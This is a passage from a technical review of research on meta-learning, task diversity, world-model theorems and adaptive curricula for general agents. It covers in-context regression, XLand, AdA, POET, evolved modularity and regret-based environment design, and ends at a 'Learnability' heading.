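Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that meta-learning can also happen without separate tasks. If an agent has a finite number of memory states and follows one endless stream, it must return to at least one of those states again and again. Cutting the stream at each return produces pieces that can serve as separate tasks.

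### How many tasks it takes

If a network trains on only a few tasks, the best predictor for those tasks may be useless on others. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, which turned an input x into an output:

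$$y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The transformer received up to 16 inputs and predicted each one's output from the examples before it. Its training tasks came from a fixed set of M lists, and the test used lists outside that set.

Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The specialist is restricted to the M training lists and finds which of them fits the examples. The generalist allows for any list, using a standard method called ridge regression. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the specialist and did badly on new tasks.

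To find the threshold, they gave the transformer more examples of each training task. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks (M). Below it, the extra examples made the transformer more like the specialist, but above it, the extra examples made the transformer more like the generalist, and it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

The specialist always has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a perfectly trained transformer would have remained a specialist. This one became general because its training did not fully minimize that error. The Bayesian argument shows that a network can adapt within the range of its training tasks, but it cannot explain the ability to go beyond them, which seems to come from how training works in practice.

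The threshold varies with the size of the model and the length of the lists. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled when the lists went from 8 numbers to 16, and again when they went to 32. This growth is slow compared with the range of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the length of the list. But the tasks all had the same form and differed only in their numbers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many kinds of chore a robot would need to train on.

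Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested whether the ability to learn from examples carries over to different material. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels. The transformer memorised the tasks when there were few of them, and learned to recognise which familiar task it was facing when there were more. It needed at least 8,192 tasks before it learned to classify from examples on new tasks.

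They then showed the transformer 99 labelled pictures from various collections and asked it to classify the hundredth. They gave the same pictures to an ordinary network that updated its weights after each one. The table shows the percentage each classified correctly. Guessing would get about 10% right.

| Pictures | Transformer with fixed weights | Network that updates its weights |
|---|---|---|
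| Handwritten digits | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| Clothing | 62.2 | 50.8 |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 14.6 | 10.2 |

The transformer had trained only on versions of the digits, but it learned to classify clothing faster than the network that learned by updating its weights. Both did poorly on photographs.

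### What kind of variety it takes

A large number of tasks may not be enough if a network can do well by memorising. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues gave transformers sequences of eight labelled characters from many alphabets, followed by one more character to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a transformer could either memorise the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence.

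Looking back at earlier items helped the model label new characters only when the training data had two properties. Characters had to appear in clusters, so that the one being labelled had often appeared a few items earlier, and there had to be many different characters, each of them rare. Performance on new characters improved as the number of training characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. It also improved when a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one.

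There was usually a trade-off between memorising and looking back at earlier examples, and some transformers that began by looking back shifted towards memorising as training went on. Transformers kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in a natural language. This may help explain why language models can both recall facts and learn from examples in their input.

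The design of the network also mattered, as recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on new characters. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network did learn to adapt, but its tasks changed from episode to episode, so it could not succeed by memorising one answer.

The clusters in Chan and colleagues' data resemble the long stretches of similar situations that make tracking worthwhile. But in all these experiments, the overall mix of tasks stayed the same during training. The experiments therefore show that networks can learn to adapt without changes in that mix, at least on small problems.

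### What a general agent must have learned

Two theorems show what an agent must know if it is competent in a wide enough range of cases, regardless of how it was trained.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about causal models, which describe what influences what and how strongly. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause a storm. An agent that knows only that low readings and storms go together will make bad forecasts after someone tampers with the barometer.

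Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, for which it receives a score. They assume that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the score, which fits a weather forecast better than a robot moving furniture. They also assume that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The agent must have low regret under a very large set of shifts in the environment and must know which shift has occurred. The set includes every change that alters a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing a barometer's needle in place, and every random mixture of such changes.

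Under these assumptions, an optimal agent's decisions are almost always enough to work out the full causal model of everything that affects its score. Richens and Everitt prove this by varying the mixture of changes until the agent's best decision flips, then calculating the model's probabilities from the mixtures at which it flips. If the agent has a small regret, its decisions give an approximate model, with an error roughly proportional to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

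In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues consider an agent whose actions change its environment and who can receive many different goals. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as finding a machine, repairing it and reporting back. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules never change. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

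The agent's choices then reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.5 and an agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound applies to an agent that is half as successful as possible on goals of up to 101 steps. To recover the probabilities, Richens, Abel and colleagues give the agent a choice of two ways to meet a goal and note which it pursues, since a competent agent will favour the one more likely to succeed. They also prove that this method cannot recover the probabilities from an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can be optimal without knowing them.

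### Whether the experience must come in sequence

The theorems limit which agents can be general, and therefore what training data can be adequate. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can adapt to shifts only if its training data contains enough information to identify the causal model. For example, records of barometers and storms can show which causes which if they include days when someone tampered with the barometer, but records from normal conditions alone generally can't.

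Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. This supports a form of the variety claim and fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that new rules matter more than new goals.

But the theorems depend only on what the finished agent does, so the varied conditions need not come one after another. If two robots would act identically in every situation, the theorems apply equally to both, even if one learned from a shuffled archive and the other from a carefully ordered series of homes.

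Shuffling also doesn't have to destroy information. If each barometer record has a label showing whether someone had tampered with the instrument, the records identify the same causal model in any order. Without those labels, it may help to keep records from the same day together, but the days can come in any order. Timing matters when it is part of what the agent must learn, as when a bandit's arms swap every twenty pulls on average. Even then, a fixed archive can store whole sequences, as in Genewein and colleagues' experiments.

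An experiment by Richens, Abel and colleagues shows that a fixed record can be enough in a very small world. Their agent learned from a record of random actions in an unchanging environment with 20 states and five actions. Longer records let it handle longer goals, though it always failed completely on some goals. The order of experience could still affect how easily a neural network learns from the same information, and neither theorem addresses this.

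The theorems also give some conditional support to the claim that an agent must never stop learning. Richens, Abel and colleagues note that an agent will need to do some learning as it acts if it cannot feasibly learn an accurate model in advance. This is close to the big world argument and, like that argument, does not show that the agent's weights must change.

### Limited memory

A network with fixed weights can adapt only through what it stores in memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor with no memory cannot in general match the Bayesian predictor, however large it is. Kirsch and colleagues found that the amount of memory a network could use was a much better predictor than its number of weights of how well it learned new tasks.

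An agent's memory also has to work over long periods. The networks in Genewein and colleagues' study trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and their predictions became steadily worse relative to the Bayesian algorithm's when they were tested on sequences of up to 4,096. Kirsch and colleagues note that ordinary learning algorithms may process millions of examples, and that networks that learn only from their input still had difficulty doing this. A robot that runs for a year would receive a much longer sequence of inputs than any of these.

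Like Kumar and colleagues, Ortega and colleagues suggest that quick relearning may matter more than retaining every skill. An agent could then learn one general method of relearning and store it in its weights. They add that it is unclear how to train such an agent when its tasks don't arrive in random order.

### Tasks outside the training range

A network that has learned to exploit a pattern may do worse when the pattern is absent. Wang and colleagues trained some of their networks on bandits where a good left arm always meant a bad right arm. These networks did worse on bandits with unrelated arms than networks trained on such bandits. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues' networks were no longer guaranteed to predict near-optimally when the changes followed a different pattern than in training.

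The most serious weakness of the argument is that a robot's maker can train it only on futures that someone can simulate or has recorded, even though any future can be described as a draw from some fixed distribution. A simulator of household life might include broken ovens and new pets, but it cannot include an appliance that works on a principle nobody has thought of. The robot may cope with such an appliance if its general methods of learning carry over, as Kirsch and colleagues' transformer coped with images of clothing. Otherwise it will need new training.

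### Tasks too hard to learn without preparation

The Bayesian result also assumes that training finds the right weights, which may take a very long time. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer made almost no progress for about 35,000 training steps before it suddenly began to learn. More tasks made this delay longer, and some runs with many tasks had still not begun to learn after 50,000 steps.

Larger batches of tasks shortened the delay. Using the same labels in part of every batch removed it. Kirsch and colleagues compare this to a curriculum, because the transformer could solve the easier, repeated part first and then learn the rest. But the proportion of easy tasks stayed the same throughout training, so the transformer progressed from easy to hard without any change in the task distribution.

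Wang and colleagues also found that easier tasks can prepare a network for harder ones. Networks trained only on bandits with a large gap between the arms did about as well on a bandit with a small gap as networks trained on it, and sometimes slightly better. Networks trained only on the small gap did relatively poorly on larger ones.

A fixed mix of tasks can provide some preparation for harder tasks if it includes enough easy ones. A robot that never earns a reward at a crowded table might still learn if some of its tables hold a single cup. However, if tasks are drawn at random from billions of possibilities and only a few are useful at the robot's current level, the robot will spend most of its training on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

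## Experiments in which the training tasks change as the agent improves

Stooke and colleagues built a system that automatically chose tasks in XLand to suit the agent's current ability. They reported that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed there, which is important evidence that the task distribution must shift.

### What makes up a task in XLand

Each task in XLand combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the starting layout, with floors at different heights, ramps between them, movable objects such as purple cubes and yellow spheres, and a position for each player. Each player has one of two kinds of gadget. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

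Software builds a goal for each player from four relations (being near, on, seeing and holding), which it can join with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. A round lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and a player earns a point for every step in which its goal is met. Players know their own goals but not each other's. The agent doesn't see its points either, so it has to judge from the scene in front of it whether it has succeeded.

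A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes, and goals of moderate complexity allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Many of these games differ only in the colours named in their goals, but others require very different behaviour, such as finding a hidden object or guarding a hilltop against a rival. Co-players add variety, because the best way to get a sphere depends on whether the other player ignores it, wants it too or attacks on sight.

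The physics and controls are the same in every XLand task. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, XLand therefore varies goals and layouts much more than rules, although an unfamiliar co-player can change the result of the same action.

### How the system chooses training tasks

The system first generates a candidate task. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it passes three tests:

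$$\Pr[R_{\text{agent}}>m_1]<q_1,\qquad \Pr[R_{\text{agent}}>R_{\text{random}}+m_2]>q_2,\qquad \bar R_{\text{random}}<m_3$$

R is the score in a round, R̄ is the average score, and the m's and q's are adjustable thresholds. The left test rejects tasks the agent has already mastered. The middle test rejects tasks on which the agent does no better than chance, which are probably too hard for now. The right test rejects tasks that random actions can solve.

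Suppose m₁ is 450, q₁ is 0.1, m₂ is 2, q₂ is 0.9 and m₃ is 5. If the agent scores between 20 and 300 in its ten rounds and the random policy scores between 0 and 4, the system accepts the task. If the agent scores over 450 in several rounds later in training, the system will reject the same task. A task on which the agent now scores nothing may be accepted once the agent has improved.

The thresholds that determine which tasks are useful can also change as the tasks do. In a method called population-based training, Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared them on a separate set of tasks. When one agent clearly outperformed another across these tasks, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changed some of the copy's thresholds and learning settings.

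Stooke and colleagues repeated the whole process for five generations. Each later generation began with new networks, which learned partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent (called distillation) for their first four billion steps. The best agent from each generation also became a co-player for later ones.

The first two generations trained with self reward-play, in which the agent earned reward for achieving its goal, then for undoing what it had achieved, then for achieving it again. This encouraged the agent to experiment with its surroundings. The other three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

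As the agents improved, the accepted tasks became harder, though no one had planned the sequence. Co-players grew stronger, games became more competitive, goals could be met in fewer ways, and agents had to change more things in the world before they earned any reward.

The process produced a succession of networks rather than one that kept learning. When Stooke and colleagues let the fourth generation continue training alongside the fifth, the fifth overtook it even after the same amount of training, so starting again with a new network worked better than continuing with the old one.

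### What the finished agent could do

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 11,746 tasks kept out of training. These consisted of 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each repeated with seven different co-players. The agents' weights stayed fixed during the tests.

Since a good score on one game may be poor on another, the researchers divided each score by an estimate of the best score that a group of trained agents could achieve. They examined the distribution of these normalised scores because an average can hide complete failures.

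| Result on the held-out tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100 per cent because the yardstick is the play of other agents, which may be far from perfect.

The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could do. Almost all the tasks on which it earned nothing were impossible even for a person. For example, some required the agent to make another player hold an object or to put that player on a particular floor. In one other task, a rare bug had put the target out of reach.

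This standard is easy to meet, since one point out of a possible 900 is enough. The 10th percentile is better evidence of general ability, because it shows that the agent did reasonably well even near the bottom of the range. By that measure, the agent was general across XLand's games.

The agent's limits were clearer on 42 hand-designed tasks. It averaged 585 points on these but failed some completely. In one, it had to build a ramp to cross a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. Its training worlds had never contained a place it couldn't escape. In another, it had to lure a player that was following it onto a certain floor, and it never succeeded.

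After about 30 minutes of further training on the luring task, the agent succeeded consistently. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, the same amount of training raised the agent's reward by an average of 340 per cent, while networks trained from scratch for the same time usually received no reward. An agent with broad ability can therefore still benefit from learning, particularly when a task differs from anything in its training.

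### Change and selection together

Stooke and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see how much each contributed (ablations). Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the agent trained with the full method earned reward on 84 per cent of tasks. Removing the dynamic choice of tasks made the agent substantially worse. When self reward-play was removed as well, the agent learned no meaningful policy.

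Another set of ablations covered a later stage, when agents began by imitating a teacher. The measure was the score at the 10th percentile after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20 per cent, and then simplifying the network lowered it by about another 30 per cent. Removing the dynamic choice of tasks lowered performance by about 65 per cent.

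These large effects support the claim that training on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed with this method and this amount of training. But in the later ablation, an agent with a teacher and no dynamic tasks kept about a third of its performance, so it could still learn something. Whether it would have caught up with more training is unknown.

A more basic problem is that the ablations change two things at once. The dynamic system changes the mix of tasks over time and also discards tasks from which the agent would learn nothing. Either could explain why the system did better.

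Suppose 90% of the tasks in a pool are either trivial or impossible for an agent at every stage, and the rest are spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. The agent learns only from tasks at its current level, and it needs 1,000 of them to reach the next.

| How the agent gets its tasks | Share from which it learns | Tasks needed to complete all ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
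| At random from the pool without its useless tasks | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| Only from its current level | All | 10,000 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the changing mix is a hundred times as efficient, but a factor of ten comes from removing useless tasks, which doesn't require changing the mix over time. A budget of 100,000 tasks would be enough for a fixed distribution without the useless tasks. An agent that draws from the whole pool would finish only one level with that budget, so researchers who tested only this agent might wrongly conclude that a fixed distribution cannot work.

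Researchers could separate the two explanations by saving every task that the dynamic system accepted, shuffling them, and training a new agent on the mix. If this agent did as well as the original, the benefit would come from the choice of tasks rather than their timing. Training another new agent on the saved tasks in their original order would test whether tasks must respond to the agent's own progress or whether any sequence from easy to hard is enough. The XLand ablations include neither comparison.

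The fixed distribution in XLand was itself partly selected for difficulty. The researchers built its base collection of worlds by training an agent to find an object in a changing set of landscapes. They added a new landscape to the set if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 attempts but in fewer than half. They saved landscapes from every stage of this process and later sampled from the whole collection.

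The landscapes in the fixed distribution thus came from a finished curriculum and appeared in random order. The fixed distribution was still not competitive, which is weak evidence that removing useless tasks would not be enough. The evidence is weak because the games and co-players had not been chosen to match an agent's ability, as the landscapes had, and a task can be far too hard even in a suitable landscape.

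### Tasks with different rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand so that rules could differ between tasks. In one task, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. In another, the same combination might do nothing or destroy an object the player needed. The software could hide some or all of these rules, which the player then had to discover by experiment.

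The agent, AdA, made several attempts at each task. It kept its memory when the world reset between attempts, so it could use what it had discovered even though its weights were fixed. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

People could still solve some tasks that AdA could not. One required it to use an object as a tool to move another, which was very rare in training.

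The researchers generated a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance and compared three ways of choosing from it. The first chose tasks at random. The second used tests much like XLand's, but with a control policy that did nothing instead of acting at random. The third kept returning to tasks on which the agent's predictions of its own reward were most inaccurate, using the size of the error as a rough measure of regret.

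Both adaptive methods led to much higher median scores than random choice, on both first and later attempts. They also used computation more efficiently, even counting the computation needed to evaluate tasks. This makes the result more convincing, because a method that needs many trial rounds to find each useful task could otherwise look better than it is. Bauer and colleagues trained only one agent for each variant because they had seen little variation between repeated runs.

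The comparison is ambiguous in the same way as the one in XLand, because both adaptive methods gradually moved to harder tasks and also avoided useless ones. The task pool never changed, so every task that AdA learned from was also available to the agent that trained on random tasks, but that agent met the useful ones less often.

Bauer and colleagues provide clearer evidence about variety in another experiment, which compared a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with the pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. They used the same method to choose tasks from each pool. Agents that trained on the larger pool did better on held-out tasks, especially the ones they found hardest, and the advantage was greater for the larger of two networks. So even 200 million tasks were too few for an agent to get the full benefit of variety, at least with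 a large enough network.

They also compared tasks in varied landscapes with tasks in a single empty room. To keep the number of tasks equal, they gave the room thousands of different arrangements of objects. Larger networks helped less in the empty room, which suggests that the number of tasks alone is a poor measure of variety. However, the agents in the two conditions started by imitating different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

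A varied and changing mix of training tasks was not enough on its own. An ordinary recurrent network the same size as AdA's failed to adapt, even though it trained on the large pool with an adaptive choice of tasks. Adding attention, a mechanism that let the network use information from particular earlier moments, recovered most of the lost performance.

Agents also kept improving for longer if they had trained on longer episodes. Those trained on up to six attempts per task did not keep improving beyond 13 attempts, while those trained on up to 24 could improve for much longer, in episodes of more than half an hour. Longer memory extended this improvement further, but gave no such benefit to agents trained on only a few attempts. An agent with fixed weights may therefore need to practise adapting over long periods during training to be able to do so in use.

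As in XLand, starting again with a new network helped. Bauer and colleagues trained a network for 25 billion steps, then had a new network of the same design imitate it before learning further. The new network did much better than the old one, even after counting the training steps of both. They suspect that the old network had formed bad internal representations early on and could not get rid of them. If so, continuing to train the same network on well-chosen tasks is not always the best way to improve an agent.

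### Reaching hard tasks by way of other tasks

XLand and AdA show how adaptive tasks affect broad ability. An earlier system, POET, offers evidence on the narrower question of whether an agent can master a very hard task without first practising others. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tested this question at Uber AI Labs with a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground.

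POET starts with one agent training on one flat course. When an agent does well enough on its course, the system makes slightly altered copies of the course and keeps some that are neither too easy nor too hard, preferring unusual ones. Each new course gets its own agent, which trains on that course. Up to 20 courses are active at a time.

The system also regularly tests agents on each other's courses. If an agent from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over. A line of agents can therefore pass through several courses in an order that nobody planned.

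Wang and colleagues first tested whether an agent could learn the resulting hard courses directly. They used the same learning algorithm as POET, started with untrained networks and made five attempts at each of five courses. Success required a score of 230, which POET's agents exceeded. The best scores from direct training ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Many of these agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because the penalty for falling over was 100 points.

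The result is good evidence that a given algorithm can be practically unable to learn a hard task from scratch. But direct training uses a single fixed course and no easier ones, so its failure doesn't show that training on a fixed mix of many courses would also fail.

In a second comparison, the agent trained on a simple curriculum. It began on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the system made some of the obstacles slightly larger until they matched the target course. The agent had the same number of training steps as POET had used on the series of courses leading to that target. It often mastered the least difficult targets but fell short on the harder ones.

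This result counts against a simple version of the shift claim. The tasks changed over time and became harder only when the agent was ready, but this was not enough. POET's advantage came from having several lines of courses and moving agents between them. When Wang and colleagues prevented agents from moving between lines, POET no longer solved any courses in the most difficult category.

In one case, an agent had learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this agent back to the flat course, where it developed a faster, more efficient walk and scored 349. The original agent, after the same amount of further training on flat ground alone, scored 309 and never learned to stand.

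A designer planning a path from easy to hard would have had no reason to send an agent to a harder course to improve its walking on flat ground. The example therefore supports practice on varied tasks more than it supports any particular order. An agent that alternated between flat ground and stumps from the start might also have learned to stand.

POET's comparison with the simple curriculum has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose target courses that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The simple curriculum's training budget also excluded the computation POET used on other lines of courses, so POET used more computation in total, although it solved many other courses in the process.

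More importantly for general ability, POET trains each agent for a single course. Together the agents can handle a wide variety of courses, but a single agent may not be able to. POET's results show that training on other tasks first can make a very hard task learnable, but they don't show that this produces a general agent. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, also says that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

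### Evolution with goals that switch

In XLand, AdA and POET, the system chooses tasks partly by how well the agents perform. Experiments in simulated evolution can test the effect of change more directly, because researchers can switch the goal back and forth regardless of performance. In these experiments, the circuits or networks in a population vary at random, and those closest to meeting the current goal produce the most offspring.

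Successive goals can share parts. For example, suppose a circuit has four inputs, A, B, C and D. Its first goal is to give a signal if A differs from B and C differs from D. Its second goal is to give a signal if at least one of those pairs differs. Both goals require the circuit to detect a difference within each pair, and only the final step, which combines the two results, changes.

A modular circuit, whose parts work largely independently, could have one detector for each pair. When the goal switched, only the part that combines the detectors' results would need to change. A circuit that mixed all four inputs might need changes throughout.

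Kashtan and Alon (2005) found that switching between goals of this kind led populations to evolve modular networks. Over many switches, the populations seemed to move towards designs that needed only small changes to become good solutions to any of the goals. Evolution towards a fixed goal usually produces non-modular networks. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better on the goal. Even a population that starts with a modular solution soon loses it, because many different connections between the parts would slightly improve performance.

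Switching goals can also make evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted the generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. Switching between goals could dramatically reduce that number "in certain cases", especially when the goals shared parts, even though the population spent some of its time evolving towards other goals. One explanation is that a switch can dislodge a population from a mediocre solution that no small change would improve, much as the stumps forced POET's walker to stop crouching.

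The effect depends on how the goals change. *Facilitated Variation*, a study of how such populations adapt to new goals, found that their genomes carried information about past goals, which prepared them only for related future goals. For example, a population that has evolved to detect differences within pairs may quickly learn another task that uses those differences, but it has no such advantage on an unrelated task.

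*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that switching goals produce modular networks only at certain rates of change, and not in every kind of network. It adds that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or how to design suitable goals for training artificial networks. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated networks faced alternating targets but did not become more modular under any of the settings tested, even when only half of each target alternated.

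Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, offer a rival explanation for modularity that does not involve changing goals. They argue that modularity can arise because connections use resources. A nerve fibre, for example, takes material to build and energy to maintain. If evolution favours networks with fewer or shorter connections, it will tend to remove links between parts that have little to do with each other.

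Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on a simple eight-pixel eye. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* explains that a network can solve this problem by checking the left and right sides separately and then combining the results. Networks that evolved for performance alone were not modular and adapted slowly to new environments. When Clune and colleagues also rewarded low connection costs, the networks became significantly more modular and adapted more readily.

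Switching goals and connection costs may each be enough to produce modularity. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* says there is no consensus on the mechanisms. But if connection costs can produce networks that adapt easily, changing goals are not necessary for this. An AI developer might be able to get the same benefit by changing the training reward instead of the sequence of tasks.

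Related goals may not need to alternate either. The study of alternating targets contrasts its results with an earlier model by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, in which networks did become modular. That model presented two partly overlapping targets at the same time. The two models also differed in other ways, including how they represented genes, so the timing may not explain the different outcomes, but the earlier model still shows that a fixed set of related goals can be enough to produce modular networks.

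## Curricula tested against random sampling of tasks

The XLand and AdA experiments did not show whether their agents needed a changing mix of tasks or just fewer useless tasks. Other researchers have compared curricula with domain randomisation in smaller simulated worlds, where training runs are small enough to repeat five or ten times each.

Most of these experiments use an approach called unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies a simulated world with adjustable features, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values. Each choice produces one task, or level. At stage t of training, the agent tries to increase

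$$\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\Lambda_t(\theta)\,V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

Here Θ is the set of all possible levels, Λ_t(θ) is the probability of training on level θ, and V is the average score of policy π on that level. Domain randomisation keeps Λ the same at every stage, while a curriculum changes it as the agent improves, so the task distribution shifts even though the set of possible tasks is fixed.

### Designing levels by regret

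Walls in random positions rarely form a proper maze. If a second network designs the levels and earns reward when the agent fails, it has a different fault, because it can simply wall off the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed rewarding the designer for the agent's regret instead:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\theta}(\pi')-V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

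Regret is zero on levels the agent plays perfectly and on levels no agent can solve. It is high only where the agent does badly and could do better.

Since the best possible score is usually unknown, their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second player, the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train. In each round, the designer places the start, the goal and then the walls, one at a time, and both players attempt the level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The designer and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

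If the antagonist's best score is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the designer's reward is the difference, 0.6. If the designer blocks access to the goal, both players score 0 and its reward is 0. Faster solutions score higher, so the designer gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist masters that level, the designer has to find a harder one.

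Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the protagonist's worst regret on any level is as small as possible. The protagonist will then also solve every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that success scores far enough above failure. However, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, and they consider it unlikely with neural networks.

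PAIRED's agents solved two difficult mazes designed by people in 40 and 18 per cent of trials, while agents trained by domain randomisation never solved either. The gap depends heavily on how researchers set up the random baseline, and later experiments on similar mazes found a much smaller one, so the result is weaker evidence for a curriculum than it appears.

### Replaying and editing random levels

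Training a network to design levels is difficult. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead uses randomly generated levels and an algorithm that chooses which ones the agent should repeat. The algorithm scores each level by the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own reward. Levels that the agent sometimes solves get high scores because its predictions are often wrong, while levels it can't solve get low scores because it soon learns to predict failure.

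Scores go out of date as the agent changes, so the method also favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a while:

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}}+\rho\,P_{\text{staleness}}$$

Suppose there are three levels and ρ is 0.3. In one version of the method, the probabilities from the scores are proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the levels with the highest, middle and lowest scores. Each level's probability from staleness is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played it.

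| Level | Probability from score | Episodes since last played | Probability from staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.55 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Middle score | 0.27 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Lowest score | 0.18 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.31 |

On a benchmark of 16 video games, an agent trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. Prioritised replay significantly improved its performance on the unseen levels in 10 of the games, compared with uniform sampling of the same 200 levels. The improvement therefore came from how often, and when, the agent played each training level. This is good evidence that changing the mix of levels can help, although agents trained with uniform sampling could also play new levels.

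Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, connected this method to regret. They replaced the original score with one of two estimates of it. Positive value loss counts only the errors in which the agent did better than it had predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's predicted score on a level from its best score so far on that level. If an agent once scored 0.8 and now predicts 0.3, the estimate is 0.5. Both estimates rely on the agent's own record, so they can miss a better strategy that the agent has never found.

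They also found that the agent should learn only from replayed levels and use new random levels only to find ones worth replaying. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a fraction p of training uses levels chosen for maximum regret. At equilibrium, the agent's worst regret is within 2(1 − p) of the lowest achievable. This bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, if half the training uses random levels, and it falls to 0 if none does. In maze and car-racing experiments, agents trained this way did better on unfamiliar courses, despite learning from less data.

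*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which builds on good levels by making small random edits to them, something replay alone can't do. It may begin with an empty room. After the agent trains on a level, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks and has the agent play the new version without learning from it. ACCEL adds the new version to its collection only if the estimated regret is high. Since a small edit usually changes the difficulty only a little, one useful level can lead to many others.

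On mazes much larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53 per cent of the time and prioritised replay's agents 25 per cent. The other methods, including domain randomisation, failed. Parker-Holder and colleagues also used ACCEL to train a single agent on obstacle courses like those in POET, which had trained a separate agent for each course. It reached nearly 75 per cent of the optimal score across five kinds of course, almost three times the score of the next best method, but it succeeded only 12 per cent of the time on a varied set of extremely difficult courses.

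Another experiment tested whether training has to start with simple levels. Editing levels improved results even when the first ones came from the ordinary random generator. Starting with simple levels made more difference in the walking task than in the mazes.

### Learnability

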